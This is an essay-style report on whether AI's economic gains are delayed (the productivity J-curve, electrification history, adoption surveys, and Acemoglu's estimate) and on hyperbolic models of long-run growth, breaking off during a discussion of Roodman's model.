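American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used that delay to explain why computers seemed to have done so little for the economy. Economists now make the same argument about AI. If they are right, weak productivity figures today could come before large gains, as Amara's law predicts. But the figures would also be weak if AI had little economic effect.

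### How electricity changed factories

A typical factory of the late nineteenth century had one large steam engine. The engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines (BBC, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*). The machines had to be near the source of power, so owners stacked them on several floors, in buildings strong enough to bear the weight.

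Many factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, house them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest.

American factories took decades to switch from steam to electric motors. Electric motors provided less than 5% of their mechanical power in 1899, and David found that reaching half took about two more decades. Steam engines still provided about 80% at the turn of the century, according to Devine (1983). By 1929, 45 years after electric motors were first used in a factory, their share was about 78%.

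Productivity gains also came late. David's later paper with Gavin Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, reports that total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for over a quarter of a century, then by about 6% a year from 1919 to 1929. TFP is the output that measured labour and capital do not account for.

Owners had good reason to wait, because a working steam plant was already paid for and the new layout usually required a new building. The new layout made most sense for firms that were expanding anyway. David estimated that the growth of motor capacity accounted for about half of the acceleration in productivity growth in the 1920s. Wages had also risen after the First World War, when fewer immigrants arrived, which gave owners a reason to save labour.

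The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, was then growing by about 1.5% a year. Growth rose to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. David published his comparison five years before this rise began, so he did not choose it with hindsight. But the late gains from computing lasted only about a decade, and growth fell back to about 1.5% in the 2010s even though firms kept buying computers and software.

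### Investment that statisticians miss

David argues that the gains arrive late because firms are slow to reorganize. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) adds that official figures misstate productivity during the reorganization. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to train staff, redesign their work and adapt their software. This effort has lasting value, as a new building does, but official statistics mostly count it as a cost rather than output.

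Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make goods worth $100,000 a year. It assigns some of them to reorganize its work around AI. Starting the following year, each dollar of this redesign adds 20 cents a year to the firm's output.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Goods produced | Value of redesign | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10.0m | – | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 90 |
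| 2 | 10 | $9.2m | $1.0m | 92 |
| 3 | 5 | $9.9m | $0.5m | 99 |
| 4 | 0 | $10.5m | – | 105 |

The firm's measured productivity falls by a tenth and then rises to 5% above its starting level, a pattern called the productivity J-curve, even though its true productivity never changes. In year 1 the firm still produces $10 million of value, but statisticians count only the goods and leave out the redesign, which is also an output. In year 4 it produces $10.5 million, of which $0.5 million is the return on the earlier redesign, but statisticians don't count the redesign as an input and credit everything to the 100 workers.

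For a whole economy, the error in TFP growth depends on how fast investment is growing. In simple form, the formula is

true growth − measured growth = m × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here s is visible investment in the technology as a share of output, and m is the hidden investment that accompanies each visible dollar. Investment grows at rate g_I, and the capital built up by past investment grows at rate g_K.

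If firms spend 1% of output on AI equipment and software, and each dollar comes with $5 of hidden investment, then hidden investment (m × s) equals 5% of output. While investment grows by 30% a year and the capital stock by 20%, measured TFP growth is half a percentage point too low. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock grows by 10%, measured TFP growth is a quarter of a percentage point too high. Once both grow at the same rate, the error disappears, however large the hidden investment is.

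The hardest number to find is m. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices, assuming that investors see value that accountants leave out. If a firm is worth much more than its recorded assets, they treat the excess as hidden capital and the cost of installing it. After correcting for hidden investment in computer hardware and software, they estimate that American TFP was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017, a gap that had built up over decades.

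An earlier draft, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), treats each kind of investment separately. Research and development involves a lot of hidden investment but hardly distorts measured TFP growth, because firms have increased it steadily for decades. By 2016, investment in hardware had slowed enough to make measured TFP growth slightly too high. Software was still in the J-curve's dip, decades after firms began buying it.

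The draft also found that hidden investment could not explain why TFP growth slowed after 2004. Correcting for it raised estimated growth more before 2004 than afterwards, so the estimated slowdown rose from 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points a year. This result assumes that m stayed constant.

The reliability of these estimates depends on how closely share prices track hidden capital. Investors may also pay more for a firm because it has little competition, or because they are too optimistic. The draft had no suitable data on individual firms for software and hardware, so it relied on a 2002 study that linked each dollar of computer capital to about $12 of market value, with a standard error of about $4. The correction for software was still noticeable with smaller multipliers, but its size depends heavily on the multiplier used.

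### The dip in American manufacturing

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve in individual businesses, using two sets of Census Bureau data on manufacturing. One comes from a mandatory survey of about 28,500 plants in 2021, in which managers answered questions about AI technologies such as machine vision and about the use of AI in tasks such as maintenance and sales forecasting. The other covers about 55,000 firms in 2012 and 2017 and tracks their growth until 2021.

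The data predate generative AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that only 22.8% of plants reported using any AI in 2021. They combined the plants' answers into an index of AI use and estimated the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher, a measure of how much businesses typically differ.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on productivity |
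|---|---|
| Similar plants with more and less AI, 2021 | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about −2% |
| Plants that used more AI because they did not lack expertise | −44% |

All three estimates are negative, even though better-managed firms tend to adopt new technology earlier, which should have biased the estimates upward. The 44% figure comes from a question about obstacles to using AI. Plants whose managers did not report a lack of expertise scored 0.08 of a standard deviation higher on AI use, and their labour productivity was about 6% lower. The method divides this productivity gap by 0.08, so if AI caused the whole gap, a full standard deviation of AI use would cause a far larger loss.

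Dividing by such a small number also magnifies any mistake about twelvefold. If something other than AI made those plants 1% less productive, it would create an apparent loss of about 11%. McElheran and colleagues looked for such a problem in two groups of plants where expertise made no difference to AI use, and found only small productivity gaps that could be due to chance. They also apply the estimate only to the roughly 3% of plants that were close to adopting AI. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size.

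McElheran and colleagues found that plants using more AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. They conclude that AI disrupted production, so part of the J-curve was a real fall in output and not just investment missing from the accounts.

In the comparison between 2012 and 2017, the estimated effect of AI was positive for the youngest firms, zero for those about 13 years old and negative for older ones. Older plants that adopted AI tended to drop useful practices, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers. The researchers attribute about half of those plants' productivity loss to this. Firms trying to enter new markets lost less than others, but firms with a cost-cutting strategy did not.

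The later gains are much less certain. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher on AI use in 2017 had 0.8% more employment growth, 0.5% more revenue growth and 0.3% more labour productivity growth over the next four years. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* describes the initial decline as temporary. The two figures measure productivity in slightly different ways, but a 0.3% gain recovers only about a sixth of a 2% loss. The study therefore finds a dip and the beginning of a recovery, but no rise above the starting level.

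Even that recovery may be overstated, because the researchers could follow only firms that survived until 2021. If some firms failed because AI had disrupted their production, the survivors' average overstates the benefit of adopting it.

### American productivity in 2026

In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson reports that US labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. He calculates that ten years of this faster growth would leave income per person 7% higher than it would otherwise be. Total factor productivity shows a similar pattern, so the improvement is not simply due to firms giving each worker more equipment.

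Productivity began accelerating before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when investment in AI was still small, which suggests that something other than AI started the acceleration. Americans also started more businesses and changed jobs more often during the recovery from the pandemic, and both can raise productivity. But Syverson thinks AI may be contributing by now, because firms have adopted it quickly and investment in it was large enough by 2025 to stand out in national statistics.

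Syverson also compared sectors of the economy. Those that had adopted more AI by 2025 tended to contribute more to the acceleration, but the link is weak and could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, with little AI and a large productivity gain. Without retail the link is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping a sector because it does not fit.

The J-curve model predicts that official figures will understate productivity growth while investment in a new technology is growing fast. Anyone who attributes the faster productivity growth since 2022 to AI therefore has to argue that its benefits already outweigh the hidden cost of adopting it. A more cautious supporter of the J-curve could say that the faster growth has other causes and that most of AI's benefits are still to come.

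McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit (earnings before interest and tax) stayed at 37%. This would fit the early years of a J-curve, when firms pay for training and redesign before they benefit. But profit is an imperfect guide to productivity, because competition can force firms to pass the gains on to customers. The share would also stay at 37% if the same firms were earning much more from AI than before.

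Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied software development, where AI is unusually capable. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. At the 180% figure, developers were doing more than twice as much coding per release as without AI.

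Some of that extra coding may be hidden investment, such as tests and tools that will make later releases easier. Some may add little, or still be awaiting review. Delay explains the downloads less well, since people could already have downloaded the additional releases if they wanted them.

### Is the gain late or just small?

Syverson writes that even persistently slow growth in measured productivity would not show that AI is having no effect. On its own, this argument makes the J-curve nearly impossible to refute, because its supporters can count fast growth as the payoff and slow growth as the dip. Testing the theory requires an estimate of hidden investment that does not come from the productivity figures.

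Even a rough estimate of hidden investment would help, because a long delay requires a great deal of it. Hiding half a percentage point of growth in one year requires hidden investment to rise by about 0.5% of output. Hiding that much every year for ten years requires it to reach about 5% of output, or about $1.5 trillion a year in the American economy of 2026. Any returns that had started to appear would raise the required sum. Firms could hardly spend that much on training and redesign without leaving traces in payrolls, consultants' fees and managers' time.

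We can't tell from the history of electrification how long AI's productivity gains will take to arrive. Factory owners were slow to change partly because their buildings lasted for decades, whereas firms can run AI on computers and networks they already have. Their working habits may be harder to replace, as was the case at the older manufacturing plants. Earlier work by Syverson and his co-authors suggests that official figures can understate productivity for well over a decade after a new technology arrives.

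A firm's gains may also come suddenly instead of gradually. A reader commenting on Syverson's essay objected that David's factories gained nothing until their owners rebuilt them. That is a little too strong, since replacing the steam engine alone brought some savings. But if each firm has to reach a threshold before it benefits, early results are a poor guide to the eventual gain. National productivity could still rise smoothly, because firms would reach the threshold at different times.

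The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a small gain and not a delayed one. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates the gain in TFP over ten years by multiplying the share of economic activity that AI affects by the average cost saving:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of these within ten years. Early experiments with chatbots suggested savings of about 27% on labour in such tasks, or 14.4% of their total cost. Multiplying the two shares by the 14.4% saving gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the ten years. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53% because AI will probably help less with tasks that have no clear measure of success.

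A gain of 0.66% over a decade is less than 0.07% a year. If Acemoglu is right, AI can explain less than a tenth of the rise in productivity growth that Syverson describes. A gain that small would be hard to see even without hidden investment.

The estimate relies on dated inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27% is based on experiments with models from 2023 or earlier. If firms used AI for four-fifths of the affected tasks and saved twice as much on each, the same formula would give 4.6% over ten years, which is seven times the original figure but still under half a percentage point a year. Much larger gains would require AI to affect far more than 20% of tasks, create valuable new products or speed up research, as it does in models of explosive growth. Acemoglu does not expect new scientific discoveries to have a large economic effect within ten years.

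Statisticians could do more to tell late gains from small ones. The Census Bureau could ask firms how many hours their staff spend on retraining and redesign because of AI. If gains are late, those hours should be high now and fall before productivity rises. The bureau could also follow businesses from the year they adopt AI, including those that later close, and compare them with similar businesses that adopt it later or not at all. A J-curve requires the earlier adopters to end up more productive than they would have been without AI, not just to recover from the initial dip in productivity.

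Under the J-curve model, measured national productivity growth should also overtake true growth once investment in AI stops growing faster than the capital it has built up. If firms then stop reorganizing and productivity growth still does not pick up within several years, delay will no longer be a good explanation.

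## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

By May 2026, three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI, according to a quarterly survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The internet reached a similar share about seven years after it opened to commercial traffic. AI therefore appears to have spread twice as fast, though the comparison depends on the starting dates and on what counts as use. A firm whose staff consult a chatbot may not have begun to redesign how it works, which large productivity gains seem to require.

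### Why adoption levels off

Adoption follows an S-curve more reliably than performance does because, as with Brooks's social networks, a technology can reach only so many people, and their number is often known.

In the classic 1957 study, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land that farmers in each American state planted with hybrid seed. In Iowa, that share rose from 10% to 90% in about four years in the late 1930s. Alabama reached 10% about a decade later and then took longer to switch. Griliches traced the late start to seed companies, which had to breed separate hybrids for each region and began where they could sell the most. Once the seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where it raised their profits more. He put the ceiling at about 80% of the land in some southern states, so a known population sets an upper limit but doesn't guarantee that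 everyone will adopt.

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers assumed that the dates when people adopt an innovation follow a bell curve. He divided adopters into innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). The percentages come from where he cut the curve, not from a finding about people. They are also shares of everyone who eventually adopts, so anyone who says that AI has reached its early majority is assuming a final number of adopters.

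Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, turned these ideas into an equation in 1969:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

Here N is the number of people who have adopted, and M is the number who ever will. Each remaining person adopts on their own initiative at a rate p, and imitation raises that rate by as much as q as the product spreads. A 1990 review of 213 published estimates found averages of about p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year. With those values, yearly adoptions peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) ≈ 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual adopters have the product.

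| Years since launch | Share of eventual adopters reached | New adopters per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 9% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 23% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 44% | 11.0% |
| 8 | 65% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 81% | 6.3% |

The slow start comes from imitation, because early on there are few people to imitate. If p is larger than q, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on, so the curve has no S-shape. This can happen when a product is free and people can try it without waiting to see how others get on.

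### How long earlier technologies took

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 15 technologies arrived in 166 countries over the past two centuries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they found that, on average, a country began using a technology 45 years after its invention. The average lag ranged from more than a century for steam and motor ships to under ten years for the internet. The lag fell by about four years for each decade later that a technology was invented.

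A technology can arrive in a country without being widely used there. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how soon technologies arrived but widened in how intensively people used them.

Adoption within the United States has sped up too. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted trends to the spread of products such as electricity and microwave ovens among American households. The time to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. Extending the trends to 2022 gives about 8 years to reach 10% and 13 years to reach 70%. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10% of Americans, and about six more months to reach 30%.

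Epoch AI included only products that eventually reached 70%, and it acknowledges that this biases the sample. A product that stalls at 30%, for example, is left out. The trend therefore measures how quickly successful products spread, not how likely a new product is to succeed.

### How many Americans use AI

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) asked people whether they used generative AI for their job and whether they used it outside their job. The questions were modelled on ones that the US government had asked about computers since 1984. The February 2025 revision put overall use at about 40% in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Computers had reached 20% three years after the IBM PC's release, and the internet had reached 20% two years after it opened to commercial use. The journal version raised the late-2024 figure for AI to 45%.

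A separate survey supports Bick and colleagues' more recent results. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 49% of all adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. The share was 63% among people under 50, 42% among those aged 50 to 64 and 23% among those 65 and older. Leaving out the oldest group gives about 56%, close to the 58% that Bick and colleagues measured that quarter.

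Use by individuals has probably passed its period of fastest growth. In the 21 months from ChatGPT's release to August 2024, the share of working-age Americans using generative AI rose from close to zero to 45%. In the next 21 months it rose by 17 percentage points. The Bass model would produce this pattern if p, the rate at which people adopt without the influence of earlier users, were large. A large p fits chatbots because millions of people could try one for free on their own initiative.

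The ceiling on adoption is still unknown. If people adopted only on their own initiative, at a constant rate, the figures above (45%, then 62%) would imply a ceiling of about 73%. But under that formula, yearly growth should have fallen from about 15 points to 6 between August 2024 and May 2026. Growth stayed at about 10 points a year, so the formula doesn't fit.

ChatGPT had 110 million users worldwide in January 2024, 350 million that December and 500 million in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026. The number of users more than tripled during 2024 but did not quite double between April 2025 and February 2026. The average monthly gain still rose between those periods, from about 22 million to 40 million, as it does in the middle of an S-curve. These figures cover only one company's product, however, and some people who would once have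 joined ChatGPT now use a rival.

### A fair comparison with the internet

Bick and colleagues measure adoption from the launch of each technology's first mass-market product, and say they chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They date computers from the IBM PC in 1981, although three popular models had gone on sale in 1977. Starting in 1977 would make computer adoption look slower and AI's lead larger.

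The choice of starting date can also shrink AI's lead. Epoch AI considers counting from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, or from the transformer, the 2017 design that modern language models are based on. The table compares several possible starting dates for AI and the internet.

| Technology | Counted from | Years to reach about 60% of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Adoption of today's basic protocols, 1983 | 19 |
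| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 7 |
| Generative AI | Transformer, 2017 | 9 |
| Generative AI | GPT-3, 2020 | 6 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 3.5 |

AI has spread about twice as fast as the internet if both are counted from a founding invention, or both from a product for the public. If AI is counted from GPT-3 and the internet from 1995, AI is only a year ahead, and even that overstates its lead, because the internet figures include children and pensioners. But GPT-3 is a poor match for the commercial internet, because it was at first open only to developers OpenAI had approved.

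Electricity shows how much such choices matter. Epoch AI says electricity took about four decades to go from nothing to 70% of American households. The industry association CCIA's *Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025) counts from Edison's first power station in 1882 and finds that only about a third were connected after forty years.

AI also spread quickly in large part because ChatGPT ran on phones and computers that people already owned, over networks they already paid for. By contrast, the basic IBM PC cost about $1,600 in 1981, and internet users needed a modem and a subscription. Bick and colleagues think AI's low cost probably explains much of its lead outside work, where 34% of people used it after two years, compared with 5% for computers after three. At work, where employers usually bought the computers, the figures in their 2025 revision were 27% for AI and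 25% for computers. They conclude in the journal version that AI spread faster at work too, though by a smaller margin.

ChatGPT may be better compared with other apps than with technologies such as electricity. It reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than Instagram or Netflix. Meta's social network Threads reached that number in five days in 2023, because people could join with their Instagram accounts. Gaining users this quickly doesn't show that an app matters more to the economy than electricity did.

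### What firms tell the Census Bureau

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7% said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share reached about 10% by late 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) calculated that it grew by 68% in the last year the Bureau asked that question.

In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", not just in production. Measured use jumped to about 17%, because firms could now count marketing, accounts and administration. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. European firms had appeared ahead of American ones mainly because the European survey used the broader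 question.

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces census figures showing that, under the new wording, AI use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Eleven months of growth therefore added about as much as the change of question did. Each firm answers once every twelve weeks, so twelve-week averages are steadier than single surveys. The successive averages were 17.9%, 18.9%, 20.8% and 23.3%. Firms are still on the part of the curve where growth speeds up, but individuals seem to have passed it.

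The bureau then changed the wording again. From 19 October, it asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). A presidential order had required the new name. *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK) reports that in the next results, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "yes" answers fell to 24.2%. The data can't show whether the new name caused the confusion, but a forecaster who plotted answers to all three wordings as one line would see bends that don't reflect changes in AI use.

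The census also counts a corner shop and a large bank as one firm each. About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, nearly twice the share among firms with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that when 18% of firms used AI, they accounted for 32% of employment. Surveys of executives give higher figures still. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) puts use at 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

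### Differences between countries

Microsoft estimated that about one in six people in the world used generative AI in the second half of 2025. It put the share among working-age people at 24.7% in richer countries and 14.1% in poorer ones. The gap had widened by almost one percentage point since the first half of the year. The United Arab Emirates led with 64%, while the United States came 24th with 28%.

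Microsoft's figure for the United States is about half what Bick and colleagues found at the time. Microsoft uses data on the use of its own products and adjusts for people who use other devices, whereas Bick and colleagues survey people about their use. Microsoft's ranking of countries may be sound even if its levels are too low, but a survey result for one country isn't comparable with a Microsoft figure for another.

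Anthropic compares each country's use of its chatbot, Claude, with the level expected from its working-age population. In September 2025 it reported that use was seven times the expected level in Israel and about a quarter of it in India. Use was higher in countries with higher income per person. Claude's users are not typical of all AI users, and Anthropic doesn't offer it in China, but both companies' data fit Comin and Mestieri's finding. AI reached most countries almost at once, and how much people use it varies widely.

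### Hours and depth of use

The share of people who use AI is the highest of the available American measures of adoption. The other measures fall quickly as the definition of adoption becomes stricter.

| Measure, second quarter of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Working-age adults who use generative AI | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% |
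| Work hours in which people used it | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimate | 2.2% |

The second row comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) and the last three from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the same survey. Other surveys give different results for use at work. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a Federal Reserve survey in October 2025 found one worker in four using generative AI on the job, compared with Bick and colleagues' 41%. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one research team found a decline.

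The share of work hours involving AI rose 54% from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, from 4.1% to 6.3%. The share of workers using AI each week rose 39% over about the same period, so most of the growth came from new users, and hours per weekly user rose by only about a tenth. Executives also use AI sparingly, averaging 1.5 hours a week in Yotzov and colleagues' survey. Figures based on working hours may increasingly understate use, since an agent that runs unattended overnight takes up almost none of anyone's working time.

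Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the team behind the survey, measures depth of use by task. The team asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their occupation's main tasks they performed and which AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI's help by at least half of the people who performed them. Even in jobs where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different things.

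Firms that have adopted AI often say they have not fully integrated it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme, and 86% used AI. Only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The owners are not typical of small businesses, but because they are enthusiastic about AI, their low rate of full integration is stronger evidence that adoption is often shallow.

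In most firms, AI has spread the way a new search engine does, person by person and with little redesign of work. Comparing its spread with electrification would require a count of the firms that have reorganized around AI, and no regular survey provides one.

### Where mistakes are costly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly where errors have serious consequences. One of their examples is a tool that the hospital software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but when researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that has had this experience will want to test the next tool on its own patients, which takes time even if the tool is good.

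Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 systems that organizations use to make decisions about people, such as who gets bail or insurance. Nearly all relied on statistical methods that are decades old. Simple models are easier to check and to defend in court, and regulators often demand both. Organizations also have to change their routines, contracts and training, which Narayanan and Kapoor think they can do only as fast as people can adapt. They accept that many people quickly tried generative AI, but think this is weak evidence of how fast it will enter such work.

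The task data offer some support. Medical secretaries use AI at a rate of 16.8%, although a standard measure of what AI can do predicts 61%. Use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance. In early October, 27.6% of health care businesses used AI, more than the average for all firms. That doesn't necessarily contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because the figure includes both doctors' offices that use AI to write up notes and those that let it choose a drug, and they expect delay only for uses like the second.

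Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the main reply in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He agreed that firms have to do a lot of tedious work to fit a chatbot into their operations, but he argued that an AI agent able to work like a remote employee would need much less, because it could join a company as a new hire does, reading the documents and using the existing software. He therefore expected adoption to come suddenly once such agents were good enough. Agents could also do much of the technical work of adoption themselves, such as converting old records and connecting programs that were never designed to work together.

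How much this shortens the delay depends on what causes the delay. Agents can write software for a hospital, but they can't make patients in a clinical trial recover sooner, and a manager who would be liable for an agent's mistakes has a reason to adopt it slowly even if it is cheap. The two sides could therefore agree about a marketing firm but still disagree about a hospital. The reply also holds only if agents can operate ordinary office software, and METR's time horizons are much shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen.

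Experience may matter as much as agents do. Workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, and the Equitable Growth column suggests that learning to use it in one area makes people more willing to try it in others. If so, use will deepen as today's new users gain practice, even without better models. The faster growth among firms during 2026 fits this explanation and Aschenbrenner's equally well, and it also fits the early part of an ordinary S-curve. The census does not distinguish between a firm that uses a chatbot for its newsletter and one that uses agents to do its accounts.

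## Does long-run economic history show acceleration rather than an S-curve?

Critics who expect AI to follow an S-curve mostly argue from single technologies, such as aircraft or filament bulbs. The history of the whole economy looks more like acceleration. World output took many centuries to double in ancient times, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019. If growth has been speeding up for millennia, a forecast that AI will speed it up again extends the long-run trend, which would have to break for growth to continue at today's pace.

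### How a quantity can reach infinity on a fixed date

The equation for hyperbolic growth is

y′ = ay^(1+b)

where a and b are positive constants. The proportional rate, y′/y, is ay^b, so it rises as y rises. Setting b to zero gives back the exponential. Dividing both sides by y^(1+b) and integrating gives

y^(−b) = y₀^(−b) − abt

The right-hand side falls steadily with time and reaches zero at

t = 1/(ab·y₀^b)

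At that moment y is infinite. With a = 0.01, b = 1 and a starting value of 1, growth begins at 1% a year. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first 100 years. An exponential that started at the same rate would have reached only 2.7 by year 100. With a smaller b, y still becomes infinite, but later. If b is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and y becomes infinite in year 200.

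The same algebra links the date when growth would become infinite to the current growth rate. With T years left until that date, the proportional growth rate is 1/(bT), so any predicted date implies a growth rate for today.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois applied such an equation to world population. Biologists usually described animal populations with the logistic curve, because animals such as fruit flies in a bottle multiply until crowding stops them. Von Foerster's group argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. They fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The best-fitting value of b was close to 1, and the fitted curve went to infinity in late 2026.

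Von Foerster and his colleagues dated doomsday to Friday 13 November 2026 and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not literally believe the prediction and wanted to draw attention to population growth.

For three decades the formula did better than many demographers' projections. Population began to fall behind it around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). For 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, but the actual population was 7.8 billion. The forecast date has now passed with world population at about 8.3 billion, and Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) cites a United Nations projection of a peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Population growth that once fit a hyperbola therefore now looks something like an S-curve. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s,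 within a few years of the forecast's publication.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group had an equation that fitted the data but no economic theory to explain it. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a theory, based on two assumptions, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology, A, then improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, p:

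A′/A = gp

where g is the research productivity of one person. The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Until recently, better technology led to more people and not to richer ones, because population grew until income fell back to subsistence. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. Population's growth rate is therefore proportional to technology's, which is proportional to population. That is the hyperbolic equation with b = 1.

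If the theory is right, the growth rate divided by the population should be roughly the same in every period. The first three columns below come from Kremer's data.

| Period beginning | Population | Growth per year | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.64% |
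| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.41% |

From the first row to 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold, so the last column changes surprisingly little. Growth between the rows was uneven, though. Population did not grow between 200 and 400, and it shrank in the century of the Black Death.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have been more advanced by 1500, when contact resumed, and the five regions did rank in order of size. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If size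 made no difference, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

This is striking, but there are only five places, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. The ordering is better evidence than the magnitudes, because Kremer's model, when calibrated to the Old World, predicted about a sixth of the estimated population density of the Americas.

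### One accelerating curve or a few jumps?

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) replaced population with world output, which he thought a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He also added random yearly shocks, which change the size of the economy and therefore its later growth, so a century of good luck can make growth take off much earlier. In one of his simulated histories output explodes before 3000 BC, and in others it still has not exploded by AD 5000.

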